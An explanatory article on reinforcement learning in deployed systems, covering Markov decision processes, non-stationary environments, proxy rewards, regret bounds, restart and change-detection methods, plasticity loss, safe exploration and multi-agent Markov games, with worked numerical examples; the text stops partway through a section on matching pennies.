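# Reinforcement learning in deployed systems with changing environments and several learning agents

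## What reinforcement learning assumes and how deployed systems break it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that increase a numerical score. In supervised learning, a program learns to predict a label, such as how long a person will watch a given video. A reinforcement learning program instead picks the video, observes what the person does, and adjusts its later picks. Many of reinforcement learning's best-known successes are in games, but companies and researchers also use it to recommend videos, match drivers with riders and choose exercises for students. The standard theory assumes that the rules of the world stay the same, that only one agent is learning, and that the score always means the same thing, but all three assumptions tend to fail in systems that deal with people.

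### A video app as a decision problem

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) explains the vocabulary of reinforcement learning with a hypothetical video app. The app plays clips one after another, and the user can swipe to skip a clip. The program that picks the clips is the *agent*, and each pick is an *action*. The *environment* is everything the agent acts on, including the user. The *state* is the information that matters for predicting what happens next, which in this app might be a list of the clips the user has seen and how much of each they watched. The *reward* is the number the agent is trained to increase, such as minutes watched. The *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action.

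An engineer could write a policy by hand, such as always showing a recent clip on the topic this user most often watches to the end. But the user might get bored, and the app would never learn about topics it had not shown. With reinforcement learning, the engineer supplies only the general form of the policy and the reward. The agent tries clips, records the minutes watched and shifts toward whatever earned more. It has to use some of its picks to try clips it is unsure about (exploration) and the rest to show clips that have done well so far (exploitation).

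### The Markov decision process and the Bellman equation

The standard model of this situation is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $P$, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$, and $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, knowing the earlier history does not improve the prediction. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less, so a minute watched $k$ steps from now counts as $\gamma^k$ minutes.

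The *value function* of a policy $\pi$ gives the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from each state if it follows $\pi$ from there on:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k} R_{k} \,\middle|\, S_0 = s\right]$$

The best achievable value, $V^*$, satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \right]$$

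The value of a state is the immediate reward from the best action plus the discounted value of the state that action leads to. Suppose that, in a toy version of the app, the viewer either is fresh or has tired of their favorite topic, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Viewer | Clip shown | Minutes watched | Viewer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Favorite topic | 5 | Tired |
| Fresh | New topic | 3 | Fresh |
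| Tired | Favorite topic | 1 | Tired |
| Tired | New topic | 2 | Fresh |

Solving the equation gives a value of about 35.8 for a fresh viewer and 34.2 for a tired one. The best policy alternates, showing the favorite topic to a fresh viewer and a new topic to a tired one.

Now suppose tastes shift a little and one entry in the table changes, so that fresh viewers watch new topics for 4 minutes instead of 3. Showing a fresh viewer new topics every time is now worth 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40, while the old policy is still worth 35.8, so the best policy has changed.

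This is why the theory guarantees a fixed best policy only when the rules are fixed. Neither $P$ nor $R$ depends on time in the Bellman equation, so (with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1) the equation has a single solution, and the actions that achieve the maximum today also achieve it on every later day. If $P$ and $R$ vary with time, each moment has its own equation, and the best action in the same state can differ from one week to the next, though a fixed policy might still happen to be best. *Statistical Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds an exception for interactions that end after a set number of steps, where the best action can depend on how many steps remain even when the rules never change.

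### Contextual bandits and the full problem

Many deployed recommenders solve a simpler problem, the *contextual bandit*. The agent sees a context, acts and collects a reward, and its action has no effect on the next context. Gazi and colleagues describe it as a Markov decision process that lasts one step. In the toy app, a contextual bandit ignores how today's clip affects tomorrow's boredom. It shows a fresh viewer the favorite topic both before and after the shift in taste, because 5 minutes beats both 3 and 4.

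A bandit fits an experiment that assigns each student once to one version of a lesson, since each decision concerns a different person. It is a poor fit for a tutoring program, which makes many decisions about the same student, because each exercise changes what that student can do next.

The choice of model also affects what a team should measure. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, an account of work at Adobe, point out that bandit methods treat every visit as if it came from a new user. The natural score is then clicks per visit, whereas full reinforcement learning would use clicks per visitor. Suppose one policy gets 20 clicks from 100 people who each visit once, and another gets 40 clicks from 100 people who each visit four times. The first has a higher click rate per visit (20 percent against 10) but half as many clicks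 per person. The policy influences how often people come back, and a per-visit score doesn't measure that effect.

### Learning before use and learning during use

In *offline learning*, engineers train a policy on stored data or in simulation and then keep it fixed during use. In *online learning*, the system updates its policy during use, from the data it produces. Ride dispatch systems are commonly trained on historical data, run for an extended period while collecting new data, and then retrained, according to *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023). The ride company Lyft instead built a matching system that updates in real time.

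Fixed policies have an impressive record on stable tasks. Gran Turismo Sophy, a program that beat champion players of a racing game, learned entirely in simulation and did not learn while racing. Gazi and colleagues attribute its success partly to a faithful simulator and partly to the core of the task staying the same from race to race. Researchers disagree about whether a fixed policy is also safer when the task changes.

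The line between online and offline learning has become less sharp. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys models that adapt with frozen parameters. Such a model takes its recent interaction history as part of its input, so its behavior can change a good deal without retraining, even though the function from history to action stays fixed. A video app built this way could respond within minutes to a user who starts skipping cooking clips. In a changing environment, however, old history may describe conditions that have ended, and the model has to distinguish the parts that still apply.

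### When the environment does not stay the same

An environment is *stationary* if its transition and reward functions do not change over time. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) models a non-stationary environment as a sequence of Markov decision processes with the same states and actions but different transition and reward functions. The functions $P_0, R_0$ apply up to time $T_0$, then $P_1, R_1$ apply until $T_1$, and so on. This model suits sudden changes, but conditions can also drift gradually or return to an earlier pattern, as they do every December.

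Theocharous and colleagues regard trends and seasons as always present in recommendation. Ride dispatch went through a more severe change in 2020, when demand fell sharply at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic while many drivers kept working for some weeks. Driver numbers then fell too, and demand recovered unevenly across locations over the next two years. Lyft models each driver's situation as a Markov decision process in which the state is the driver's location and time together with local supply and demand, the action is to serve a request or stay idle, and the reward is the money earned. In such a model, 2019 estimates of a downtown location's value would have been of little use by mid-2020. Azagirre and colleagues state that a ride platform in production violates the stationarity assumption, and give this as a reason for learning online.

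Tutoring programs face slower changes. Gazi and colleagues say these programs have to accommodate, among other things, new groups of students, new curricula and new kinds of data, such as eye tracking. A policy fitted to last year's students may suit this year's less well, even though the change is gradual.

### When other learners share the environment

The single-agent assumption fails whenever something else in the environment is also learning. In the video app, creators study which clips the app promotes and make more like them. Gilbert and colleagues count this loop as a source of drift in the environment. In ride dispatch, the matching algorithm runs alongside others that route drivers and hand out coupons and incentives, and the drivers and riders adapt as well. A tutoring program has a second learner by design, the student, who learns the material and may also learn that a few wrong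 answers bring easier exercises.

To the first agent, another learner looks like a change in the world. Let $P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$ be the true transition rule, which depends on agent $i$'s action and on the actions $a_{-i}$ of everyone else. Agent $i$ experiences only an average over what the others do:

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

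When the others update their policies $\pi_{-i}$, the average $P_i$ changes, although $P$ has not.

Suppose a matching algorithm sends an idle driver to the airport, where the chance of a request is 80 percent when a coupon is on offer and 40 percent otherwise. If a separate algorithm offers coupons half the time, the overall chance of a request is 60 percent. If the coupon algorithm then learns to offer them every time, the chance rises to 80 percent, even though riders respond to coupons as before. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the general point that an agent's expected return can change while both its own policy and the underlying environment stay the same.

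Change caused by other learning agents is harder to deal with than random noise, which an agent can average out. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning: A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) stresses that this change comes from structured learning. The other agents may be learning partly in response to the first agent's latest update, so what the first agent needs to learn keeps changing as it learns. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) contrasts this with the single-agent case, where converging on one fixed best strategy is enough.

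When an agent ignores the other learners, the usual proof that it will settle on a good policy no longer applies, and it may never settle. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: A Selective Overview of Theories and Algorithms* (2019) notes that such agents can still perform acceptably in practice. Another approach is to model all the agents together, as in a Markov game, where their joint actions determine what happens.

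### When the reward is a stand-in, or changes

A computer must be able to measure a reward, but it often cannot measure the goals of a deployed system. Designers therefore use a *proxy reward*, a measurable number that stands in for the goal. For example, watch time is a proxy for whether people find an app worthwhile. A proxy can fail even in a stationary environment. If alarming clips hold people's attention but leave them wishing they had not watched, an agent rewarded for watch time will learn to show alarming clips.

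YouTube's ranking system has used several proxies for viewer satisfaction. It first promoted videos that attracted views, but this rewarded videos that people clicked on and then abandoned, so YouTube switched to watch time in 2012. According to a spokeswoman cited by Fortune (2019), YouTube changed again in 2016, to a "focus on satisfaction". YouTube has since described a measure called valued watchtime, which counts only videos that viewers rate four or five stars out of five in a survey. Most viewers do not answer the survey, so a second model predicts the ratings they would have given. A ranking system that uses these predictions relies on an estimate of a proxy for satisfaction. In September 2026 the marketing news site PPC Land reported an interview in which Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, said, "No metric on its own is a good indicator of value." Beaupré also said that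 the weight of each signal varies between people, and from moment to moment for the same person.

Much of this history concerns ranking by supervised learning, but a reinforcement learner doing the same job would have had its reward replaced several times, and each replacement changes the function $R$ in the Bellman equation. Ride dispatch has a similar problem. A driver's earnings are easy to record, but the company also cares about pickup times and the number of riders served. Azagirre and colleagues attribute most past improvements in Lyft's matching to better ways to score and filter possible matches. In a tutoring program, correct answers are the obvious proxy for learning, but a policy can raise their number by choosing easy exercises, and a new curriculum can change which answers should count.

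### Four sources of change after deployment

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, sort these troubles by where the change comes from:

- The agent's own actions. A recommender that keeps suggesting one kind of content changes what the user wants to see, and a dispatcher that sends a driver across town changes where drivers are available.
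- Outside events. Seasons, aging hardware, market shifts and new regulations alter the environment whatever the agent does.
- Changed goals. The people responsible for the system revise what they want from it, so the reward function changes even if the rest of the environment does not.
- Situations never met in training. These include rare and very costly events to which the agent, having never seen one, may give no probability at all.

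The first and last items can occur even when the rules of the world stay fixed. In the toy app, the agent causes the viewer to tire of a favorite topic, but this fits inside an ordinary Markov decision process because "tired" is one of the states. If the state leaves out whatever the agent is altering, the change looks like non-stationarity to the agent. Real recommenders are probably often in that position, because a viewing history is a poor record of a person's tastes. New situations are difficult because the world is larger than any training set, and usually larger than the agent's capacity to represent it.

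Behdin and colleagues conclude that an agent should keep learning when it cannot reach an optimal policy and a trustworthy reward signal is still available after deployment. They accept that some systems, such as a checkers program that has provably solved the game, need no further learning.

### A hidden variable can look like change

Data can drift even when the environment's rules are fixed. Suppose a parent and a child with steady tastes share a tablet, and the video app has no record of who is holding it. Cartoons do well all afternoon and then fail in the evening. In the logs, this looks like one user whose preferences keep shifting. If the app could add the person's identity to the state, most of the apparent change would disappear. Gazi and colleagues make the same point about *partially observable* processes, in which the agent sees only an incomplete or noisy signal of the true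 state. The observations in such a process can look non-stationary and dependent on the distant past even though the hidden dynamics are neither. In principle, the agent can always restore the Markov property by using its entire history as the state, but that state may be far too large to learn with.

Whether an environment counts as changing may depend on how we describe it. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023), in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*, give an example with two actions. The first pays 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The second pays 1 or 0 depending on a fair coin, hidden from the agent, that is flipped at every step. For the second action, the same data fit both a success rate that keeps jumping between 0 and 1, which makes the problem non-stationary, and a constant success rate of 0.5, which makes it stationary.

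The choice of description affects how good an agent appears to be. Always taking the first action earns 0.8 per step on average, and no agent that can't see the coin can do better. An agent that could see it would earn 0.9. Dynamic regret is the reward lost compared with a policy that is best at every moment, so even the best possible agent has a regret of 0.1 per step forever. Liu and colleagues then vary the probability $q$ that the coin is flipped again at each step. After a success, the second action succeeds again on the next step with probability $1 - q/2$. At $q = 0.01$ that is 99.5 percent, and an agent that tracks recent results gains a lot by staying with the second action until it fails. At $q = 1$ it is 50 percent, and recent results carry no information about the next one.

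## Learning methods for an environment that changes

A learning agent estimates the expected reward of each action from the rewards it has received. When the environment changes, some of those rewards are out of date, and the agent needs a rule for how much weight to give them.

### Step sizes and the price of fast tracking

The simplest such rule is a step size. After each reward $R$, the agent moves its estimate $Q$ of the action's value part of the way towards $R$:

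$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(R - Q)$$

If the step size $\alpha$ is $1/n$ at the $n$th reward, $Q$ is the plain average of all rewards so far. If $\alpha$ is constant, each round multiplies the weight of every earlier reward by $1-\alpha$, so older rewards count less.

Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 for 100 rounds and then 0. Ten rounds after the change, an agent that estimates the action's value with a running average has an estimate of 100/110, or 0.91, while one that uses a constant step size of 0.1 has an estimate of $0.9^{10}$, or 0.35. If another action reliably gives a reward of 0.5, the agent with the constant step size switches to it after seven rounds of zero reward, while the agent with the running average takes more than 100.

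Estimates that adapt quickly to change are less accurate when nothing changes. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. After 1,000 rounds, the running average is typically within 0.02 of the true value, 0.5, and it keeps improving. With a constant step size of 0.1, the typical error stays at about 0.11 however long the agent learns, so the agent will often rate this action below one that always gives 0.45. A step size of 0.01 cuts the error to about 0.035, but the estimate in the first example is then still 0.90 ten rounds after the change.

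Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, describe this as a tension between "remembering" and "forgetting". They also worked out how much reward an agent must lose in a changing environment even when it balances the two as well as possible.

### Dynamic regret and the variation budget

Their setting is a bandit problem with $K$ actions and $T$ rounds, in which each reward lies between 0 and 1. Let $\mu_t^k$ be the expected reward of action $k$ in round $t$, and $\mu_t^*$ the highest of these. If the agent takes action $a_t$ in round $t$, its dynamic regret is

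$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu_t^* - \mu_t^{a_t}\right)\right]$$

Much of the older theory compared the agent's performance with that of the single best action in hindsight. That standard is too easy in a changing environment, because even the best single action may perform well only briefly.

The *variation budget* $V$ caps the total change over the $T$ rounds:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_k \left|\mu_{t+1}^k - \mu_t^k\right| \le V$$

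If one action's expected reward falls from 1 to 0 and nothing else changes, the total change is 1, whether the fall takes one round or a thousand.

Besbes and colleagues proved that the lowest regret any algorithm can guarantee is of order $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to a factor that grows slowly with $K$. For a fixed number of actions, this is of order $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. If $T$ = 1,000,000 and we ignore constants, the regret is about 10,000 when $V$ = 1, or 1 percent of the most the agent could earn. When $V$ = 1,000, it is about 100,000, or 10 percent. In a stationary environment it would be about $\sqrt{T}$, or 1,000.

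The proof uses a hard case in which the $T$ rounds are divided into batches, and a random draw at the start of each batch makes one action better than the rest by a small margin $\varepsilon$. Telling this margin from noise takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ tries, so if a batch lasts only that long, the agent loses about $\varepsilon$ in every round. There are $T\varepsilon^2$ batches, and each new draw uses about $\varepsilon$ of the budget, so $V = T\varepsilon^3$. The total loss is $T\varepsilon$, which equals $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. With $T$ = 1,000,000, the margin is 0.01 and a batch lasts 10,000 rounds for $V$ = 1, while the margin is 0.1 and a batch lasts 100 rounds for $V$ = 1,000.

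No algorithm can do better than this lower bound in every environment within the budget, even if it is given $V$. Nor can an algorithm catch up with change that never slows. A steady drift of 0.001 per round gives $V$ = 1,000 over a million rounds and $V$ = 10,000 over ten million, and the bound is 10 percent in both cases.

An agent may do better than the bound in a particular environment, especially one with some structure. If the environment changes only in jumps, with $L$ stable stretches, the best achievable regret over $T$ rounds grows as $\sqrt{LT}$ (Wei and Luo, 2021, *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*). For ten stretches in a million rounds, that is a regret of about 3,200.

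In a Markov decision process the transitions can change as well as the rewards, so *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a budget for each. It measures regret by comparing the value of the agent's policy with the best value in every episode. Some methods for gradual change reach the same $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ rate, with $T$ now counting episodes. For abrupt change, *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) proved the first lower bound, of order $\sqrt{SAH^3NT}$ for $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and $N$ changes. With 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, $\sqrt{SAH^3}$ alone is about 2,800, partly because the total reward in an episode can now reach 20.

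### Windows, discounts and scheduled restarts

A sliding window keeps the last $W$ rounds of data and drops the rest. Discounting keeps all the data but multiplies the weight of each observation by a factor $\gamma$ every round. A constant step size of 0.1 amounts to a discount of 0.9, which gives a memory of roughly ten rounds. A scheduled restart resets the agent's estimates at fixed intervals.

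In *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, Wei and Srivastava (2021) took a standard bandit algorithm, which picks the action with the highest plausible reward, and made three versions of it using a sliding window, a discount on older data, and periodic resets. They proved that all three achieve the optimal order of worst-case regret (the reward lost compared with always choosing the best action) when a variation budget limits the total change in expected rewards. However, an engineer needs an estimate of how much the environment will change to set the window, discount or reset interval correctly.

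The restart schedule of Besbes and colleagues shows this dependence explicitly. Their algorithm gives every action a weight and picks actions mostly in proportion to their weights, while always leaving each action some chance of being picked. It raises an action's weight when that action earns a reward. After $(K \log K)^{1/3}(T/V)^{2/3}$ rounds, it restarts by resetting all weights to 1. With two actions and a million rounds, it restarts about every 11,000 rounds if $V$ is 1 and about every 110 if $V$ is 1,000. A team that guesses $V$ badly will restart far too rarely or far too often.

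Besbes and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulation on two actions whose expected rewards rose and fell in opposite phase. With the budget $V$ fixed at 3, regret grew roughly as $T^{0.70}$, close to the predicted $T^{2/3}$. When $V$ grew as $3\sqrt{T}$, the measured exponent was 0.92, somewhat above the 0.83 that the theory gives for long horizons.

Fixed schedules also do poorly when the environment changes abruptly but rarely. Wei and Luo note that windows, discounts and periodic restarts with fixed settings achieve at best $L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ regret over $T$ rounds, even when the number of stable stretches, $L$, is known. For ten stretches in a million rounds, that is about 21,500, compared with the optimal 3,200.

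No single forgetting rule suits every pattern of change. In *Flow-Corrected Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Contextual Bandits*, Naghdi and Baheri (2026) tuned three forgetting rules (a window, a discount and a restart schedule) on five simulated problems and compared them with an algorithm that never forgets. Of these four, the window did best under steady drift, and restarts did best when conditions switched between a few regimes. The algorithm that never forgets did best when rewards cycled around a constant average.

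### Restarting without knowing how much will change

Wei and Luo proposed MASTER, a method that needs neither $V$ nor $L$. It wraps around any base algorithm that works well in a stationary environment and gives an optimistic estimate of the best achievable reward before each round.

1. MASTER divides time into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds.
2. Within a block, it schedules fresh copies of the base algorithm at random, with lengths from one round up to the whole block.
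3. In each round it follows the shortest copy scheduled for that round and pauses the others.
4. After each round it runs two tests, and it restarts everything if either finds a change.

The copies are needed because an agent that has settled on a good action rarely tries the others, so it has little chance to notice when one of them improves. A fresh copy explores from the beginning. The first test checks whether a copy earns well above the lowest forecast made so far in the block, which means some action has improved. The second test checks whether earnings are well below the forecasts, a sign that the favored actions have got worse.

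Wei and Luo claimed optimal regret rates for bandits and episodic Markov decision processes. Without episodes, their method also needs an upper limit on how long it can take to get from one state to another; otherwise, its regret is higher. Their paper contains no experiments.

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, examined the constants in MASTER's tests and regret guarantee. The first test compares a difference that cannot exceed 1 with a threshold of at least $54(\log_2 T + 1)\ln T/\sqrt{T}$. This threshold stays above 1 until $T$ reaches about 1.24 billion, or 39 years at one decision per second, so the test cannot trigger over shorter horizons. The regret guarantee is larger than $T$ up to $T = 4 \times 10^{14}$, which makes it uninformative in that range. In simulated bandit problems, MASTER behaved like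 an algorithm that restarts at random, and methods with ordinary change detectors outperformed it.

In their DARLING paper, the same three researchers also reported an error in the proof. One lemma assumes that conditioning on another event doesn't change the probability that MASTER schedules a copy, but it does. The researchers know of no way to fix this. They have competing methods, but the threshold argument is simple arithmetic on Wei and Luo's published constants.

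### Detecting changes by probing

DARLING (April 2026) checks directly for changes in the environment instead of waiting for unexpected rewards. Most of the time it runs an ordinary learning algorithm, but at regular intervals it inserts a probing episode in which it chooses actions uniformly at random. It uses the data from these episodes only to detect change.

DARLING keeps a record of the rewards and next states for every combination of state, action and step. Whenever a record grows, DARLING runs a statistical test at each point where the record could be split, to check whether the averages before and after differ by more than chance would explain. If it detects a change in any record, it resets the learning algorithm and all the records.

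The method requires the planned number of episodes, but not the number, timing or size of the changes. Its guarantee holds only if changes are far enough apart for the records to fill up and random actions reach every state with some minimum probability. Nobody can check either condition in advance. When both hold, the method matches the lower bound for abrupt change in problems with finitely many states and actions.

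Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DARLING on ten simulated benchmarks over 50,000 episodes, with up to 659 changes on average. It collected more reward than every competing method when the environment changed abruptly, and it also did well under gradual drift, which they had not designed it for. The experiments violated the theory's two conditions in almost every case, so the method seems to work in more settings than the theory covers.

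A related method for bandits, DAL, combines a base algorithm with a change detector and forced exploration. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues tested it in nine settings on synthetic and real-world data (*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, 2026), and it again outperformed competing methods. It also detected changes sooner when it learned which actions to probe instead of probing them in turn.

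Simulated rewards hide what probing costs people. In a tutoring program, a probing episode would give a student random exercises.

### Recognizing conditions that return

Restarting discards everything the agent has learned, which is wasteful if old conditions return. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (Padakandla, 2020) gives the example of a traffic signal that sets the length of each green light while the inflow of cars varies with the time of day. If the signal restarted its learning at every rush hour, it would have to relearn the rush-hour green-light lengths twice a day.

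Naghdi and Baheri's method keeps a separate set of estimates for each regime. When its prediction errors rise sharply, it checks how well each stored regime fits recent data, then reloads the best match or creates a new regime if none fits. On a simulated problem with three recurring regimes, its regret was 57.6, compared with 140.6 for the best forgetting method. Across all five problems, versions of the method suited to each pattern of change cut regret by 14 to 59 percent. The version for seasonal patterns needs to know the length of the cycle in advance.

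*How Reinforcement Learning Systems Fail and What to do About It* (Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to computer systems with changing workloads. In the paper's simulation, a proxy passes requests to ten servers, and one job in ten takes ten times as long as it should. If a request has not finished by a deadline, the proxy sends a copy to another server. A shorter deadline helps more slow requests finish sooner, but the extra copies add load and lengthen the queues. Every half second, the agent picks one of six deadlines between 3 and 300 milliseconds or turns copying off. Its reward is higher when the slowest 5 percent of requests take less time.

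In a simulation that replayed request records from a production web service, a policy trained in advance on a different workload performed poorly. Its 95th-percentile delay was 188 percent higher in one workload, and 38 percent higher in another, than under a policy trained for that workload. Hamadanian and colleagues therefore built a detector that identifies the workload from the rate and size of incoming jobs. Their system explores once for each new workload, trains a separate policy for it, and reuses that policy when the workload returns.

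Separate policies did much better than a single one when workloads changed slowly, and a 10 percent error rate in the detector did no noticeable harm. When changes were very fast, a single policy given the workload statistics did about as well as separate ones, because it encountered every workload while it was still learning. In either case, the designers had to know which features distinguish workloads. Arrival rates are an obvious choice for a web service, but it is less clear which features would indicate a student's motivation.

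### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Many deployed policies are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable weights. Training a network on new data can overwrite what its weights encoded before, an effect called *catastrophic forgetting*. In the server simulation, a single network learned one workload, then trained on others, and performed poorly when the first returned.

One remedy is to store old experience and keep training on it. Hamadanian and colleagues found that a small store lost the data from old workloads, while in a large store a new workload made up too little of the data. Splitting training between a large and a small store solved both problems but failed on a workload that was absent for a long time. A separate store for each workload handled that case but did worse when a new workload appeared late. Separate policies performed better across the schedules.

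*Loss of plasticity* is a different fault, in which the network becomes worse at learning anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on long sequences of tasks made from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, and on reinforcement learning problems. Standard networks learned later tasks less and less well, until they did no better than a shallow network. The effect appeared across many variations of the network and the learning algorithm.

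*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists three mechanisms that do not always occur together: some units in the network stop responding to any input, the weights grow very large, and the features the network computes become redundant. Early experience can also do lasting damage, because an agent that trains repeatedly on stored data reuses its first experiences far more often than later ones and may overfit to them. The survey groups the remedies into periodic resets of part of the network, changes to the network's design, and *continual backpropagation*, which keeps replacing units that contribute almost nothing.

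Combining methods for preserving plasticity can work worse than using one alone. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) added noise to three simulated control tasks. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, and helped more as observations became noisier. But resets combined with layer normalization, a common way to keep signals inside a network at a steady scale, did worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise. In the hardest settings, the main cause of failure was unstable value estimates, not gradual loss of plasticity. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the amount of random exploration also matters.

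It is unclear how much of this carries over to deployed systems. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) notes that most experiments switch tasks abruptly, and reports that networks can keep their plasticity when the change is gradual. Blending each task into the next also reduced the loss of plasticity. A tutoring program whose students change slowly from year to year may therefore lose less plasticity than the ImageNet results suggest. A ride dispatcher in the spring of 2020, however, faced an abrupt change.

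### Exploring safely while adapting

Restarts, probing and new policies all make an agent try actions whose effects it has not yet measured. In the server simulation, this could make the queues grow out of control. Once they were long enough, every request missed even the longest deadline, so the proxy copied every request and the queues grew further. Some training runs ended with tens of thousands of waiting jobs. Hamadanian and colleagues added a safeguard that turns copying off when any queue passes 50 jobs and returns control to the agent when all queues are down to 3. Without the safeguard, delays during exploration could be ten times as long as the worst delays with it.

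A fixed safeguard works as long as the designers know which situations are dangerous and have a safe policy to fall back on. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most safety limits in reinforcement learning are set at design time, whether they apply at every step, cap the expected total cost or cap the probability of a violation. A following distance that is safe in light traffic may be too short in heavy traffic.

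*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) presents a method that adjusts safety limits to current and forecast conditions. The method also spreads a total safety budget over the time remaining, so an agent that has used most of the budget has to be more careful. In a simulation of cars merging onto a highway, it led to fewer violations than fixed limits or no limits, with a competitive reward. However, the simulator supplied the traffic conditions, which a real car would have to infer.

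A second paper by the same author, *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), concentrates on the period just after a change, when the policy has not yet caught up. The method estimates current conditions from recent experience, forecasts them a short way ahead, and measures the distance $A$ between the two. From training runs it also estimates $C$, the largest shift from which the agent has reliably recovered in time. When the ratio $\rho = A/C$ exceeds 1, the method lowers the highest risk it will accept from its normal level $\tau_0$:

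$$\tau = \tau_0 - \lambda \max(0, \rho - 1)$$

If $\tau_0$ is 0.5, $\lambda$ is 0.2 and the forecast shift is 1.5 times what the agent can handle, the limit drops to 0.4. A filter then replaces any action whose risk exceeds the limit with the least risky one available.

Tomashevskiy tested this in the same merging task, with ten random seeds and traffic conditions that had an even chance of switching at each step. The benefit came mainly in short periods around the switches. Conditions that switch so often are hard to forecast, so general caution may explain part of the benefit. Neither method guarantees safety if the forecasts are poor or no safe action exists.

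Even harmless exploration has limits when the environment includes people. Gazi and colleagues observe that users of a health app may delete it if its prompts are badly chosen. They describe practical systems as a cycle in which the agent learns during a deployment, researchers analyze the data afterwards, and the team redesigns the system for the next deployment. In such systems, people do much of the adapting to change, and regret bounds do not cover that work.

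### Change that depends on the agent

Most of the theory assumes that the environment changes by a limited amount and for reasons unrelated to the agent. Wei and Luo assume that all $T$ reward functions are set before the first round. Hamadanian and colleagues state that training could not affect how their workloads changed, a reasonable assumption for web traffic.

The assumption that a learner's actions do not affect how its environment changes is a poor one for a recommender that shifts what its users want, a reminder that becomes effective again only after a pause, or Lyft's matching system, which moves drivers around the city. The usual bounds do not apply unless the state records such effects.

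Dynamic regret can then be misleading as well. Suppose a video app bores its users, so that the best available clip holds their attention for two minutes instead of five. An agent that always picks that clip has zero dynamic regret, because it is compared only with the best choice for users who are already bored. A different policy might have kept them watching for five minutes.

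## Learning methods for several agents that adapt to each other

When several agents learn at once, each changes partly in response to the others, so researchers model them together and study what their joint learning leads to.

### Markov games and Nash equilibrium

A *Markov game* has a set of states and $N$ agents, each with its own set of actions. The next state depends on the current state and every agent's action through $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, and each agent $i$ has its own reward function $R_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$. With one agent, this is an ordinary Markov decision process.

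The best policy for one agent now depends on the policies of the others. Let $V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ be the total reward that agent $i$ can expect when it follows $\pi_i$ and the rest follow $\pi_{-i}$. A set of policies is a *Nash equilibrium* if no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone:

$$V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \ge V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi_i'$$

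A *subgame perfect* equilibrium has to meet this condition after every possible history, including histories that never occur when everyone follows the equilibrium.

An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour, 2026) studies agents that all face the same bandit problem and could share their results. In one equilibrium, every agent explores alone and shares nothing. In another, one agent explores and broadcasts its results while the rest free-ride. In the paper's scheme, agents share results only with those that took their assigned action and reported it. This makes cooperation an equilibrium, and with a standard learning algorithm each agent's regret falls roughly in proportion to the number of agents.

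### Why two simple learners can cycle

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, and the opponent's payoff is the reverse. If the opponent shows heads with probability $q$, the matcher's expected payoff for heads is $q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$. When the opponent moves from 80 percent heads to 20 percent, this payoff falls from +0.6 to −0.6, although the rules have not changed. In the only equilibrium, both players show heads half the time.

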